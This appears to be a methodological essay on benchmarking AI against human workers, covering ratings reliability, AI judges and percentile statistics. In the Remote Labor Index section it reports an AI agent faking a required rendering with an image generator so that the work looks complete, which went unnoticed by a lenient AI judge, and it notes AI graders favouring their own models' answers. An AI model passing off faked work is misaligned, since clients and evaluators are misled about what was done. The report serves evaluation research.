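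The job performance measures may be part of the problem. Most validity studies treat supervisors' ratings as the measure of performance and evaluate the work sample against them. The military project instead used the hands-on test as the benchmark for judging ratings and everything else. A low correlation between ratings and test scores can mean that the test misses part of the job, that supervisors judge badly, or both. Supervisors also see qualities that a short test barely measures, such as whether someone works hard when nobody is checking.

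### Maximum and typical performance

The military researchers left those qualities out on purpose. According to the National Research Council, they tested only what people can do, not what they will do, because the entrance test has little to do with motivation. The Army's wider research programme divided performance into five parts: two kinds of technical proficiency, effort and leadership, personal discipline, and physical fitness and military bearing. Ability tests best predicted the technical parts. For the other three, measures of temperament and interests improved the predictions and were sometimes the best predictors.

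Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli (1988) examined the same distinction in *Relations Between Measures of Typical and Maximum Job Performance*. They had supermarket cashiers ring up standard trolleys of groceries as well as they could, and compared the results with records from the stores' electronic tills during ordinary work. Each measure was reliable, but the two correlated only weakly, so the fastest cashiers in the test were often not the fastest on a normal day. The researchers called the test result maximum performance, which requires that people know someone is assessing them, accept the instruction to do their best, and work for a short enough time to keep up the effort. Typical performance is how people work when those conditions don't hold.

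Nearly every human baseline for AI measures maximum performance in this sense, because paid participants know they are in a study that will end in a few hours. But a reader who hears that a system "matches the median accountant" will probably think of how an accountant performs on an ordinary workday.

An AI system doesn't get bored, but its results also depend on conditions. A developer may run a benchmark with a carefully written prompt, a high limit on reasoning and several attempts at each task, which produces a score near the system's maximum. An office worker may type one hurried sentence into a cheaper version of the same model. A sensible definition of the system's typical performance is the average quality of what ordinary users get, with their usual settings, on the tasks they actually give it.

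The number of attempts alone can make a large difference. If a system completes a task 60% of the time and its attempts are independent, at least one of five will succeed 99% of the time. People in a baseline normally get one attempt, and at work someone would have to pick out a correct answer from the five.

A fair study compares the system's best work with workers' best work, or typical work with typical work. Comparing a system's best result with workers' ordinary output overstates how well the system performs relative to workers, and comparing its output from careless prompts with workers' best efforts understates it. Even a comparison of best with best doesn't show who would do better over a month. People's everyday work may fall further below their best than the system's does, in which case the test understates the system's relative performance. Or the system's work may get worse by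 more than people's does when instructions are vague and files are missing.

### Why human validity figures don't carry over to AI

A short work sample can represent a whole job in two ways. First, if an evaluator draws tasks at random from a complete list of the job's tasks, the average score on the sample estimates the average over the list, whether a person or an AI took the test. Second, people who do well on the tested tasks tend to do somewhat better on the rest, because both sets of tasks draw on the same training, experience and general ability.

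The argument from chance holds for an AI system, although uneven skills make the estimate less precise. Suppose a system does 16 of 20 randomly drawn tasks perfectly and fails the other four completely. It averages 80%, with a standard error of about 9 percentage points. A worker with the same average, whose scores on individual tasks mostly lie between 70% and 90%, might have a standard error of 1 to 2 points. Estimating the system's average as precisely would take many more tasks.

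Random selection can't cover tasks that were left off the list, so for those tasks evaluators of people rely on the correlation between abilities. That correlation is only moderate even in people. The National Research Council reports that among Marine riflemen, land navigation scores correlated at 0.64 with the total score, while hand grenade scores correlated at 0.13. A general aptitude score correlated at 0.51 with land navigation but at less than 0.20 with tasks that mainly involved handling weapons. A test of map reading alone would therefore have been a poor predictor of who could shoot, although some of the low correlations reflect noisy measurement, since the grenade task was also unreliable.

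AI systems acquire their skills differently from people, so even this moderate link may not hold for them. The military tests were also designed to spread out people's scores, so their developers avoided tasks that nearly everyone would pass. That makes sense for ranking soldiers, but in a comparison with AI it leaves out tasks on which a system might do worse than every worker.

AI abilities are also correlated, since newer models tend to beat older ones on most benchmarks. This is a good reason to expect the better of two models on one set of tasks to be better on another, but it doesn't show where either model ranks among workers. Two systems could both improve on every task and still be far above people at arithmetic and below them at noticing when a supplier sounds nervous.

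The validity coefficient of 0.33 has the same limit. It measures how closely differences in people's test scores correlate with differences in their job performance, so it isn't evidence that an AI system will do well or badly at work. A comparable figure for AI would require test scores and job performance measures for many systems. Those systems would also have to differ enough to count as separate cases, which is doubtful when a few developers train most of them by similar methods. For a single system, an employer will probably learn more by trying it on a random sample of the firm's own work and checking the results.

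### Time, tools and help from AI

Test conditions affect people's ranks as well as their scores. A tight time limit favours fast workers, and a generous one favours careful workers. Familiarity with the setting matters too. The Navy tested its machinist's mates in an engine room like the one where they served, whereas Mercor's accountants had to close the books of companies they had never seen. An evaluator interested in established employees could give participants a few days with the company's files before the test, but one interested in new hires or outside contractors should not.

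Tools raise a harder problem, which examiners met long before AI. The American SAT began to permit calculators in 1994, and the US National Assessment of Educational Progress sorts mathematics questions by whether a calculator helps with them. AI differs from a calculator because it can often do the whole task. Peh and colleagues deal with this by estimating an "AI floor" for each task, meaning the chance of success for someone who uses the cheapest strategy available, such as sending in the AI's answer unchanged. If c is the floor and F is the chance that a person can do the human part of the task, then:

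chance of success = c + (1 − c) × F

If the AI alone succeeds 80% of the time, someone who can do the human part half the time will succeed 90% of the time, and someone who can't do it at all will still succeed 80% of the time. With scores this close, the task reveals little about who is skilled. In this model, the floor multiplies the information a task gives about a person by 1 − c/P, where c is the AI's success rate alone and P is the person's chance of success with the AI. Here that is 1 − 0.8/0.9, or one-ninth, so it would take about nine such tasks to give as much information as one without a floor.

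Ranking the AI against people who use it is also partly circular. If every participant copied the system's answers, the system would rank about average however good or bad it was. Peh and colleagues screen out tasks that the AI can pass alone, so that copying it is rarely enough to pass. In their grading tests, only one plain copier in 155 reached the passing standard. This screening makes the test better for measuring people, but the test would be useless for ranking the AI, which scores badly because the designers chose tasks it fails.

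Whether participants may use AI therefore depends on the claim. A baseline without AI is right for comparing a system with human skill. An employer deciding whether to replace a team that already works with AI needs to know what that team produces with its usual tools. Both studies should name the AI model that people could use, because a newer model can change the baseline within months.

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, argue that the field should test how well people and AI work together instead of pitting them against each other. They reason that developers improve what benchmarks measure, so benchmarks that pit AI against people steer development towards replacing workers. Such benchmarks also neglect abilities that matter in shared work, such as asking a good question or building a common understanding of the problem. *A Case for Centaur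 Evaluations* (2025), in which "centaur" refers to humans and AI solving tasks jointly, adds that joint tests can be harder and more realistic than existing ones.

Someone who disagrees with the point about incentives, which concerns what developers ought to build, could still have good reasons to test people and AI working together. One is that solo scores predict joint results poorly. Peh and colleagues cite ChatBench, a 2025 study in which an AI's accuracy on its own did not predict the accuracy of people working with it. They also cite 2026 research that found ability with AI to be a distinct trait from ability without it, so the best unaided workers may not be the best at using AI.

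There is still a strong case for testing AI alone. Employers already give AI agents whole tasks without supervising each step, and a team's score would include human corrections that those agents won't receive. A team's score is also hard to interpret without a solo score. Peh and colleagues report from a 2024 review that people with AI did better on average than people alone, but often worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, a comparison that requires solo scores for both.

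Kulveit and colleagues would keep solo tests as a cheap first screen, and they accept that a self-driving car has to be tested by itself. They also sketch a study in which programmers and an AI system work on real software issues under four conditions: people alone, AI alone, both together in real time, and both taking turns. The people-alone and AI-alone results could support a percentile claim if the programmers were a fair sample of the profession. The other two conditions would show whether adding a programmer improves on what the AI does by itself.

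## Ratings: how far judges agree about workers and their work

Most employers rely on supervisors' ratings to assess their staff, and few give work-sample tests. A manager scores each employee on a form, often once a year, and the company may use the scores to decide pay and promotions. An evaluator who wants to compare an AI system with a company's "top performers" will usually have to use these ratings to identify them. Judges also have to rate the work itself when a checklist can't capture its quality, as with a marketing plan. In both cases, a worker's or a system's percentile depends partly on who did the judging.

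### How far supervisors agree

Researchers measure agreement between supervisors, called interrater reliability, by having two of them rate the same workers separately and correlating the scores. *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings* (Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt, 1996) combined earlier studies and found an average of 0.52 for ratings of overall performance. This estimate rests on 40 samples with 14,650 people, according to *Meta-Analysis of Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (Salgado and Moscoso, 2019). The 1996 analysis also put the stability of a single supervisor's ratings over time at 0.81, which is much higher than the agreement between two supervisors.

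Personnel psychologists have used 0.52 as a standard figure ever since, although about three-quarters of the workers it was based on came from one 1990 study of 79 companies. In that study, each worker was rated by their direct manager and by someone else in a good position to judge, who may have known the work less well. Speer, Delacruz and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-analytical estimates of interrater reliability for direct supervisor performance ratings*, limited their analysis to 22 samples in which both raters directly supervised the worker, and found an average of 0.65. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) also found an average of 0.65, from 132 samples, but advises against using one average for every job because agreement was 0.57 for managers and 0.68 for other workers.

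Agreement also depends on what the ratings are for. Salgado and Moscoso found a reliability of 0.61 when researchers collected the ratings for a study and 0.45 when companies collected them for decisions such as promotion. Speer and colleagues found a smaller gap, 0.67 against 0.60. A manager whose scores affect pay may want to encourage someone or avoid a quarrel, and ratings for such decisions also tend to be more generous. An evaluator is most likely to get these less reliable ratings, because they are the ones companies keep on file.

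Judges disagree partly because employers dismiss some of their weakest staff and others leave, so the people who remain are more alike and harder to rank. Correcting the 1990 study for this raises its average reliability to between 0.64 and 0.69. That correction is reasonable for claims about everyone who might do the job, but claims about people who now hold it should use the uncorrected figure.

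### Whether disagreement is error

Scullen, Mount and Goff (2000), in *Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings*, examined what ratings reflect, using two data sets covering 4,492 managers in total. Each manager had ratings from two bosses, two peers, two subordinates and themselves. The raters' personal tendencies explained 62% of the variation in one data set and 53% in the other. The managers' actual performance, as far as the statistical model could isolate it, explained only 21% and 25%, and random error 11% and 18%. Whether the rater was a boss, a peer or a subordinate made little difference, though *Rater Source Effects Are Alive and Well After All* disputes this. Both data sets cover only managers, whose work is probably harder to judge than a clerk's.

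Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues found a similar pattern in two samples of supervisors' ratings (*Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability*). Effects related to the rater explained more than 49% of the variation, and a general impression of the worker explained more than 27%. Specific qualities, such as teamwork, explained between 1% and 11%. A form that rates ten qualities may therefore yield little more than one overall opinion.

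Psychologists disagree about how much of the variation between raters is error. In 2000, Frank Schmidt and colleagues argued that interrater reliability "is the only appropriate reliability coefficient" for correcting studies that use ratings. In their view, two supervisors rate the same worker differently because one is more lenient, an overall impression affects every score (the "halo" effect), moods change, or people make random slips. They therefore counted all of this variation as error, since none of it provides information about the worker.

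Schmidt and colleagues were responding to Kevin Murphy and Richard DeShon, who had argued that there is "no clear justification" for treating every difference between raters this way. In an example from Jackson and colleagues, one supervisor mostly sees an employee with clients, while another mostly sees the same employee organising deliveries. If the employee is charming and disorganised, the two supervisors should disagree. *Rater source factors represent important subcomponents of the criterion construct space* similarly argues that bosses, peers and subordinates may have different but equally valid views of a worker.

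Some evidence supports Murphy and DeShon's position. Jackson and colleagues cite a provisional estimate of about 0.8 for agreement between raters in fields such as healthcare and occupational safety, where two raters typically watch the same person at the same time. Agreement that high suggests supervisors elsewhere disagree partly because they have seen different work. But trained raters in standardised settings still make mistakes, so some of the disagreement must be error. Nobody knows how much, because studies rarely record which parts of the job each supervisor saw.

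This dispute matters less for the percentile than for choosing a remedy. Suppose the claim is about the whole job, but the one rating available comes from a supervisor who has seen the employee only with clients. Even if that rating is perfectly accurate, it can't show how the employee ranks at organising deliveries. Schmidt would call the resulting uncertainty error and Murphy would not, but the percentile is equally uncertain either way. If supervisors are making mistakes, they need training, but if they are seeing different parts of the job, the evaluator needs ratings from people who together have seen all of it.

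### How good "top performers" really are

Low reliability makes high ratings misleading, because the people with the highest ratings include some who are excellent and some who are merely good and have a generous boss. In the classical model, the best estimate of a worker's true standing is:

expected true z-score = √reliability × rated z-score

A worker rated at the 90th percentile has a z-score of 1.28. With a reliability of 0.52, the expected true z-score is √0.52 × 1.28, or 0.92, which is about the 82nd percentile. The true score is the average rating the worker would get from a very large number of similar supervisors, so it includes any prejudice they all share.

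The table below repeats the calculation for other reliabilities, assuming normally distributed scores. The last row uses the average of four supervisors' ratings, each with a reliability of 0.52.

| Source of the rating | Reliability | Likely true percentile of a worker rated at the 90th | Chance that this worker is truly in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company ratings for pay or promotion (Salgado and Moscoso) | 0.45 | 80th | 28% |
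| One supervisor (Viswesvaran and colleagues) | 0.52 | 82nd | 30% |
| One direct supervisor (Speer and colleagues) | 0.65 | 85th | 34% |
| Average of four supervisors | 0.81 | 88th | 39% |

Suppose an evaluator recruits everyone whom a company rates in its top tenth, as an elite baseline. If the ratings have a reliability of 0.52, about half of these workers are really in the top tenth. The group's average member is 1.27 standard deviations above the mean, at about the 90th percentile, while the average member of the real top tenth is 1.75 above it, at the 96th. A system that matches the group's average has therefore matched a very good worker, but a less exceptional one than readers would expect from the phrase "our top performers".

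Ratings also can't be used to rank an AI system directly, because no supervisor has managed the system for a year alongside the staff. At most, they can help choose the workers to compare it with. To put the system and the workers on one scale, someone has to judge what they produce.

### Experts who judge finished work

Judging a piece of work should be easier than judging a person, because both judges can look at the same thing. The best-known evidence comes from *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark that compares AI output with professionals' work. Graders from the relevant occupation read a request and its reference files, then ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work. A comparison took more than an hour on average.

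To measure agreement, the researchers scored each verdict as 1 if the grader preferred the AI's work, 0 if the grader preferred the professional's and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two graders, H₁ and H₂, is then:

agreement = average of (1 − |H₁ − H₂|)

Two graders get full credit for agreement when they pick the same winner, and half credit when one picks a winner and the other calls a tie. By this measure, the experts' agreement averaged 70.8%.

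That rate is lower than it sounds, because graders can often agree by chance. Two graders who chose at random, with no ties, would agree 50% of the time. If each picked the professional's work 70% of the time without looking at it, they would agree 58% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues found that graders agreed most about the weakest models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's and less likely to be preferred. Agreement can therefore fall as models improve, even if graders are as careful as before. In a separate check, other experts looked at work by GPT-5 that had lost to a professional's, and they judged GPT-5's version better in roughly 23% of their ratings.

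Disagreement also distorts the win rate. Suppose that every comparison has a right answer, there are no ties, and graders make mistakes independently. An agreement of 71% then means that each grader is right about 82% of the time. A system whose work is truly better in 20% of comparisons would appear to win 31% of them, because graders' mistakes give it more undeserved wins than undeserved losses. A system that is truly better in 80% would appear to win only 69%. Random mistakes thus make the gap between a system and professionals look smaller than it is, whichever is better.

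But many comparisons have no right answer. One client may want a two-page summary, while another wants every detail. If most disagreement is of this kind, the win rate needs no correction, because it describes how often a client would prefer the AI's work. Finding out which kind of disagreement is more common would require repeated grading of the same pairs, with written reasons.

### AI systems as judges

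Expert grading is expensive, so evaluators increasingly use AI graders. Patwardhan and colleagues built one on GPT-5, and it agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, about five percentage points less than the experts agreed with each other. It agreed with them less when grading the more capable OpenAI models, which fits other research showing that models often favour their own answers. An average agreement rate can hide this kind of bias, which is more serious than random mistakes because grading more tasks doesn't reduce it.

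The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a harder test. The centre helped develop the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI agents complete freelance projects to a standard a client would accept. Human evaluators normally judge the work. To see whether an AI could replace them, the researchers built an evaluating agent that opened the AI's work and the professional's in real applications and decided whether the AI's was acceptable. They adjusted the evaluating agent's threshold until it passed about 3% of the projects by four earlier systems, in line with the human evaluators' rate of 3.3%.

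They then tried the judge on two newer models. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.25%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the judge passed 18.8% and human evaluators passed 8.33%. The judge still ranked the models almost as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but its pass rates for the newer models were two to three times the human rates.

The Center for AI Safety blames the judge's poor computer skills. In one project, a client wanted realistic images of a redesigned bathroom, based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 made a crude 3D model and faked the image with an image generator. To catch this, a judge has to inspect the 3D file, and today's agents are unreliable at operating such software. An AI judge is therefore likely to miss the faults that an AI worker is likely to produce. A judge calibrated on old models also may not work well on new ones, because their work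 may look more polished and fail in less obvious ways.

AI judges can also be too harsh. The evidence comes from the worker survey by Mertens and colleagues, which had grown to more than 6,000 tasks and 60,000 evaluations by July 2026. The survey uses a nine-point scale on which 7 means usable without edits, 8 means about as good as an average worker's output, and 9 means better than an average worker's. Across all the models in the survey, 60% of outputs scored at least 7, 49.7% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9.

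The second figure is the share of outputs that raters considered at least as good as an average worker's. It is not a percentile, so it doesn't show that the models reached the median worker. Each rater had to imagine the average worker, and some may have imagined a much better one than others did.

*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) used 45,796 ratings from this survey to check AI judges. It compared workers' ratings of 4,501 outputs with those from 33 judge set-ups, built on six families of models. The set-ups differed in their instructions, in whether the judge saw outputs singly or in groups, and in whether it had extra training. Workers rated 61.1% of the outputs acceptable, meaning 7 or higher. The share rated acceptable by the AI judges ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%, depending on the set-up.

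Of the 33 AI judges, 29 gave lower scores on average than the workers did, and the median gap was 1.18 points. Claude Opus 4.7 was the harshest, at 3.23 points below the workers. At the other extreme, Llama 3.3 gave nearly everything an 8, so it passed almost everything. Evaluators can't correct AI judges with one standard adjustment, because most of these judges were too harsh, while the judge in the Remote Labor Index test usually erred by being too lenient.

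The judges were somewhat better at ranking outputs. When a worker had rated one output above another, the median judge agreed 63% of the time and the best judge 66%, compared with 50% for guessing. A simple statistical model trained on workers' ratings, using only the words in each output, reached 64%. Either the judges were picking up fairly superficial features, or the workers' ratings were too noisy for anyone to predict well.

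Each output was rated by only one worker, who reported having relevant experience, so when the worker and the judge disagree, nobody can tell which was mistaken. When Lyu and Thompson split the raters for each occupation in half and compared the average ratings, the estimated reliability was only 0.09. Occupations with so few ratings can't be ranked with any confidence, even by human judges.

### Why the right order can give the wrong percentile

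Lyu and Thompson give the example of a worker who scores five case summaries 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, while an AI judge scores them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Both rank the summaries in the same order, but the worker accepts three and the judge accepts none. This is a problem for any claim based on a fixed standard. It can also be a problem for a percentile, depending on who else the judge has scored.

Suppose human judges score accountants' reports with an average of 60 points and a standard deviation of 15, and that system A deserves 57 points and system B 63. On a normal curve, A is at the 42nd percentile and B at the 58th. If an AI judge scores both people and systems 12 points too high, the percentiles don't change. If it adds the 12 points only to AI work, perhaps because it favors the style, A rises to 69 points and the 73rd percentile, and B rises to 75 points and the 84th percentile. B is still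 ahead of A.

Checking only whether the judge ranks AI systems correctly against each other can't detect this error. A percentile requires the judge to place the systems correctly among people, so it has to score human and AI work together and be equally strict with both. The Remote Labor Index judge saw a professional's work beside each AI attempt but still went wrong because it missed faults in the AI's version.

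A judge can order the answers to every task correctly and still get the averages wrong, by exaggerating small differences on one task and shrinking large ones on another. Lyu and Thompson found something close to this in one specially trained judge. Showing it several outputs at once, along with examples that workers had already scored, improved its ordering of individual outputs. But the correlation between its average scores for occupations and the workers' average scores fell from 0.25 to 0.09, though the workers' averages were unreliable.

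Researchers should test a judge on the figure they plan to report. When Lyu and Thompson picked the judge with the best ordering, its estimate of the share of acceptable outputs was off by an average of 10.5 percentage points. Picking the judge that had come closest to the workers' acceptance rate on other tasks reduced the average error to 5.8 points. A judge can also come close to the workers' average score and still misjudge the acceptance rate. One judge's average was only 0.12 points above the workers', but its scores bunched together just above the pass mark, and it accepted 78% of outputs, compared with the workers' 61%.

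### Getting better ratings

Training helps when judges apply different standards. In frame-of-reference training, judges learn what each score means, practise on sample performances that experts have scored, and discuss why their scores differed. Laboratory studies have generally found that this makes ratings more accurate. The benefit is harder to show in a workplace, where nobody knows the correct scores. Merely warning judges to be less generous is a poor substitute, since it can lower everyone's scores without making them more accurate.

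Anchored scales build some of this training into the form. Instead of asking whether a bank reconciliation is "good", a scale might give 3 points for finding every discrepancy and 5 for also tracing each one to its cause. The anchors have to describe things a judge can see. Mertens and colleagues' scale is well anchored up to 7, because most raters can estimate how much editing a document needs, but to choose between 7 and 8 they have to imagine an average worker. Examples of real work at each level would make this step clearer. Such examples don't fully solve the problem for AI judges. In Lyu and Thompson's comparison, the typical judge that saw scored examples and rated outputs in groups still accepted only about 35% of the outputs.

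Using several raters is the most dependable way to reduce random disagreement. If one supervisor's ratings have a reliability of 0.52, the average of two has a reliability of 0.68 and the average of four 0.81. This assumes that the extra supervisors know the work equally well, but many employees have only one supervisor who knows their work that well. Additional judges are easier to find for finished work. If each grader is right 82% of the time, as in the earlier calculation, the majority verdict of three is right about 92% of the time. A system that deserves to win 20% of comparisons would then appear to win 25%, compared with 31% under a single grader. The evaluator has to take the majority on each comparison to get this benefit, because averaging all the individual votes only estimates the same distorted 31% more precisely.

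Statistical models can adjust for strict and lenient raters. The many-facet Rasch model is the best known, and for pass-or-fail scores it has the form:

ln[P / (1 − P)] = ability − difficulty − severity

P is the chance that a rater passes the work, and the other terms describe the worker, the task and the rater. If a bookkeeper's ability exceeds a task's difficulty by 1, a rater of average severity (0) passes her work 73% of the time, and a rater with a severity of 1 passes it 50% of the time. Once the model has estimated each rater's severity, being assigned a strict rater no longer puts a worker at a disadvantage.

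The model works only if raters overlap. If one person marks all the human work and another marks all the AI work, no calculation can tell strict marking from poor work, so each rater should mark some of both. The basic model also assumes that each rater is equally strict with everyone. An evaluator can add a term for whether the work came from a person or an AI, but this shows only whether some raters favour AI work more than others do. If all raters favour it equally, their preference will look like better AI work.

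Blinding is the main protection against a shared preference, and it often fails. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from files but did not change the style or content, and they acknowledge that graders may still have recognised the source. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. An evaluator can put all the work into one template and delete such giveaways, but heavier editing would change the work being judged.

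A study should therefore check whether the blinding worked. Only after giving each verdict, graders guess which piece came from the AI and say how sure they are. With 200 pairs, pure guessing would produce about 100 correct answers, give or take 7, so 130 would show that graders could often tell. Correct guesses don't prove bias, since graders may assume that the worse piece is the AI's. Asking graders what gave the AI away helps to distinguish bias from fair marking, because wrong totals are a legitimate reason to mark work down and sounding like a chatbot usually isn't.

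Each time an AI judge is used on a new model, the equivalent safeguard is to have people score a random sample of that model's work, along with some human work. This limits the savings. Lyu and Thompson could adjust the judges to match workers' overall acceptance rate almost exactly, but a constant that ignored the outputs could match it too. Adding the judges' scores to a small set of human ratings made the estimates at most slightly more precise than the human ratings alone.

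## Calculating a percentile from test scores

Once people's work and an AI system's work have scores on one scale, the percentile rank takes a line of arithmetic. Humphris, Crawford and colleagues (2013), in *UK population norms for the modified dental anxiety scale with percentile calculator*, give the standard formula, which they used to rank dental patients by how anxious they are:

percentile rank = 100 × (m + 0.5k) / N

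A system's percentile rank is 100 × (m + k/2)/N, where N is the number of people in the baseline sample, m is the number who scored lower than the system, and k is the number who scored the same. If 40 bookkeepers take a test and a system scores higher than 35 of them and ties with two, its percentile rank is 100 × 36/40, or 90. Half of the ties count because a finer test would probably have put about half of the tied people below the system.

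That percentile of 90 describes only the 40 bookkeepers who took the test. A claim about bookkeepers in general also needs a margin of error, which is large in most AI evaluations.

### How many people a percentile needs

A percentile rank is a proportion, so the usual formula for the standard error of a proportion applies:

standard error = √[p(1 − p)/n]

The standard error of the percentile is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the percentile written as a fraction and n is the number of workers sampled. It measures how much the result would typically vary across random samples of that size. About 95% of results should lie within 1.96 standard errors of the true value. With 36 workers and a system at the 90th percentile, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/36), or 0.05, so the margin is about 10 percentile points either way. Reducing the margin to 5 points requires about 138 workers.

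The approximation gets worse near the ends of the scale. For a system at the 99th percentile among 36 people, it gives a range of 96 to 102, which exceeds the maximum of 100. If the system beats everyone, p is 1 and the standard error is zero, so the interval has no width even if only a dozen people were tested. *HUME* (2025), which compares people with AI models on tasks such as classifying text, avoids zero-width intervals by using the Wilson interval, a formula for proportions that stays between 0 and 100 and extends further toward the middle of the scale.

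| People tested | Simple margin at the 90th percentile | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | ±17 | 63rd to 98th |
| 36 | ±10 | 76th to 96th |
| 138 | ±5 | 84th to 94th |
| 1,000 | ±2 | 88th to 92nd |

In Mercor's accounting study, the model beat all 12 accountants, which gives a Wilson interval from the 76th percentile to the 100th. If a system beats every worker tested, the evaluator needs a random sample of at least 29 workers to show with 95% confidence that the system is above the 90th percentile, and at least 299 to show that it is above the 99th.

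The meaning of "better than the best person we tested" depends on how many people took the test. The best of five random workers is on average at the 83rd percentile of the occupation, the best of 12 at the 92nd, and the best of 100 at the 99th. Burnell and colleagues considered requiring a system to match the top human score on all ten faculties in their framework, but they note that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

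Ties widen the interval further. In an example from Humphris and colleagues, 89 people out of 100 score below a patient and two score the same, which puts the patient at the 90th percentile, with an interval from 82 to 95. If 85 score below and ten score the same, the patient is still at the 90th percentile, but the interval runs from 80 to 97. Tests with few possible scores produce many ties. If an evaluator scores accountants only by how many of four month-end closes they got completely right, there are five possible scores, and large groups of accountants will share each one.

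Publishers of psychological tests work with much bigger samples. *Improving confidence intervals for normed test scores* found that about 1,000 people were enough for reasonably precise norms with data like those it simulated. AI evaluators can rarely pay 1,000 professionals for several hours each, but they could often pay 36 and report the interval beside the percentile at no extra cost.

None of these margins accounts for an unrepresentative sample. If volunteers are better at the work than the rest of the occupation, testing more of them narrows the margin without correcting the bias.

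### Using a normal curve to make up for missing people

An evaluator who has tested very few people can fit a normal curve to their scores and read the AI system's percentile off the curve. *Watson & Holmes* (Leelawat and Griffin, 2026) did this with five computer science undergraduates from University College London. The students and a range of AI models solved 11 cases adapted from a detective board game. They read an introduction, visited locations one by one to collect clues, and answered the case's questions again after each visit. An AI marker scored each answer from 0 to 3, and the overall score rewarded both solving the case and solving it early.

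The five students averaged 1.43, and the best scored 1.80. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 2.10, higher than all five. The Wilson interval based on that count alone starts at the 57th percentile. On the fitted curve, GPT-5 was about 2.1 standard deviations above the students' mean, which is the 98th percentile.

Leelawat and Griffin checked this figure more thoroughly than most evaluators do. They used a bootstrap, which repeats the calculation many times on data redrawn at random from the original data. They redrew the students, the 37 questions and the repeated runs of each model. With all three varying, GPT-5's 95% interval ran from the 86th percentile to the 100th. The older GPT-4.1 had an estimate of 53 and an interval from 0 to 91, which is so wide that it shows almost nothing about where the model ranked. Redrawing only the students gave GPT-4.1 a range of 1 to 82, compared with 34 to 71 for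 the questions and 45 to 61 for the runs, so running the model more often would have done little to narrow the overall interval.

Even these intervals are probably too narrow. A bootstrap can only reuse the same five students, and every repetition assumes that ability follows the normal curve, which five scores are too few to check. A standard correction for such small samples replaces the normal curve with a wider one called the t distribution. Applied to the published scores, it moves GPT-5 from the 98th percentile to about the 92nd. The abstract puts the best models in approximately the top 5% of people, but the conclusion's more cautious figure of the top 14% is easier to defend.

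### Combining tasks

A job has many tasks, and percentiles on separate tasks don't average in the way one might expect. Suppose a test has ten tasks, and workers' results on any two of them correlate at 0.3. The evaluator converts every result to a z-score and takes each worker's average. These averages vary less than results on a single task, because people's strengths and weaknesses partly cancel out. For t tasks with a common correlation r, the standard deviation of the average is:

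√{[1 + (t − 1) × r] / t}

For ten tasks correlated at 0.3, the standard deviation of workers' average z-scores is √0.37, or 0.61. A worker at the 90th percentile on every task has an average z-score of 1.28, which is 1.28/0.61, or 2.1, standard deviations above the mean. This puts the worker at about the 98th percentile overall. A worker at the 90th percentile overall needs an average z-score of only 1.28 × 0.61, or 0.78, which is equivalent to the 78th percentile on a single task. With the lower correlation of 0.19 that the Navy found between tasks for its machinist's mates, the 98th percentile would become about the 99th, and the 78th would become about the 75th.

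The same calculation applies to the profiles that Burnell and colleagues propose. If people's scores on the ten faculties correlated at 0.3, fewer than 4% of people would be above the median on all ten. Only about one person in 15,000 would have a higher average than a system at the 99th percentile on all ten. A baseline of ordinary size has too few people to confirm that by counting. Burnell and colleagues suggest that a statistical model of the tasks could give more informative scores than a simple average. They also call for further scrutiny of any system with such a profile, because no practical sample captures the full range of human ability.

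Converting scores to z-scores before averaging them keeps the task with the widest spread from dominating the ranking. If bookkeepers' scores have a standard deviation of 5 points on matching invoices and 20 points on payroll, a plain average ranks people almost entirely by payroll, even though each task nominally counts for half. An evaluator may want this if a point on either task is worth the same to an employer, but it often happens because nobody checked the standard deviations.

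Averages also hide weaknesses, which matters a great deal for AI systems with uneven skills. A system at the 99th percentile on eight of the ten tasks and at the 5th on the other two has an average z-score of 1.53, which puts it above the 99th percentile overall. Ranking everyone by their worst task instead drops the system to about the 31st percentile, because most workers score above the 5th percentile on every task.

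A bookkeeping firm could reasonably care about either figure. The average is a fair summary if the two weak tasks are drafting emails and formatting reports, because someone can correct the work afterwards. But if they are payroll and tax forms, excellent invoice matching won't make up for failing to pay staff, and the firm needs something like the critical-error rule in some medical licensing exams.

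Requiring a minimum score on every task is stricter than it looks. If the minimum on each task is the 20th percentile, 80% of workers meet it on any one task, but only about 28% meet it on all ten. A good worker can also fail because of one unlucky attempt. It is better to set minimums only for tasks where failure would cause serious harm, base them on what the job needs instead of on other workers' scores, and test those tasks several times.

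### From a win rate to a percentile

Many AI evaluations report a win rate instead of a score for each worker. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which judges prefer the AI's work to a person's. A 74% win rate usually doesn't mean that the AI is at the 74th percentile of workers.

A percentile ranks people by their usual level of skill, while a win rate compares single pieces of work, which vary in quality from one task to the next. A 90th-percentile copywriter sometimes writes a dull advertisement and a mediocre one sometimes has a good idea, so the better writer often loses when the two are compared on a single task.

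The link between the two can be calculated exactly if scores are normally distributed and there are no ties. Let s be the share of the variance in workers' output quality on a task that comes from lasting differences between workers. The remaining 1 − s comes from everything else, such as a bad morning or a subject that happens to suit someone. A system whose lasting level matches that of a worker with z-score z is z√s standard deviations of output quality above the average worker.

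The system's work varies too, and suppose that it varies by the same amount, 1 − s. In a comparison with a randomly drawn worker, the difference in quality has an average of z√s. Its variance has three parts: s from not knowing which worker the system will meet, 1 − s from the variation in that worker's output, and 1 − s from the variation in the system's. These add up to 2 − s. The system wins whenever the difference is above zero, so:

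win rate = Φ[z × √(s / (2 − s))]

Φ is the share of the normal curve below a given z-score. If s is 0.2, the square root is one-third. A 90th-percentile worker or system has a z-score of 1.28. One-third of that is 0.43, and 67% of the curve lies below 0.43, so a worker or system at the 90th percentile wins only about two comparisons in three.

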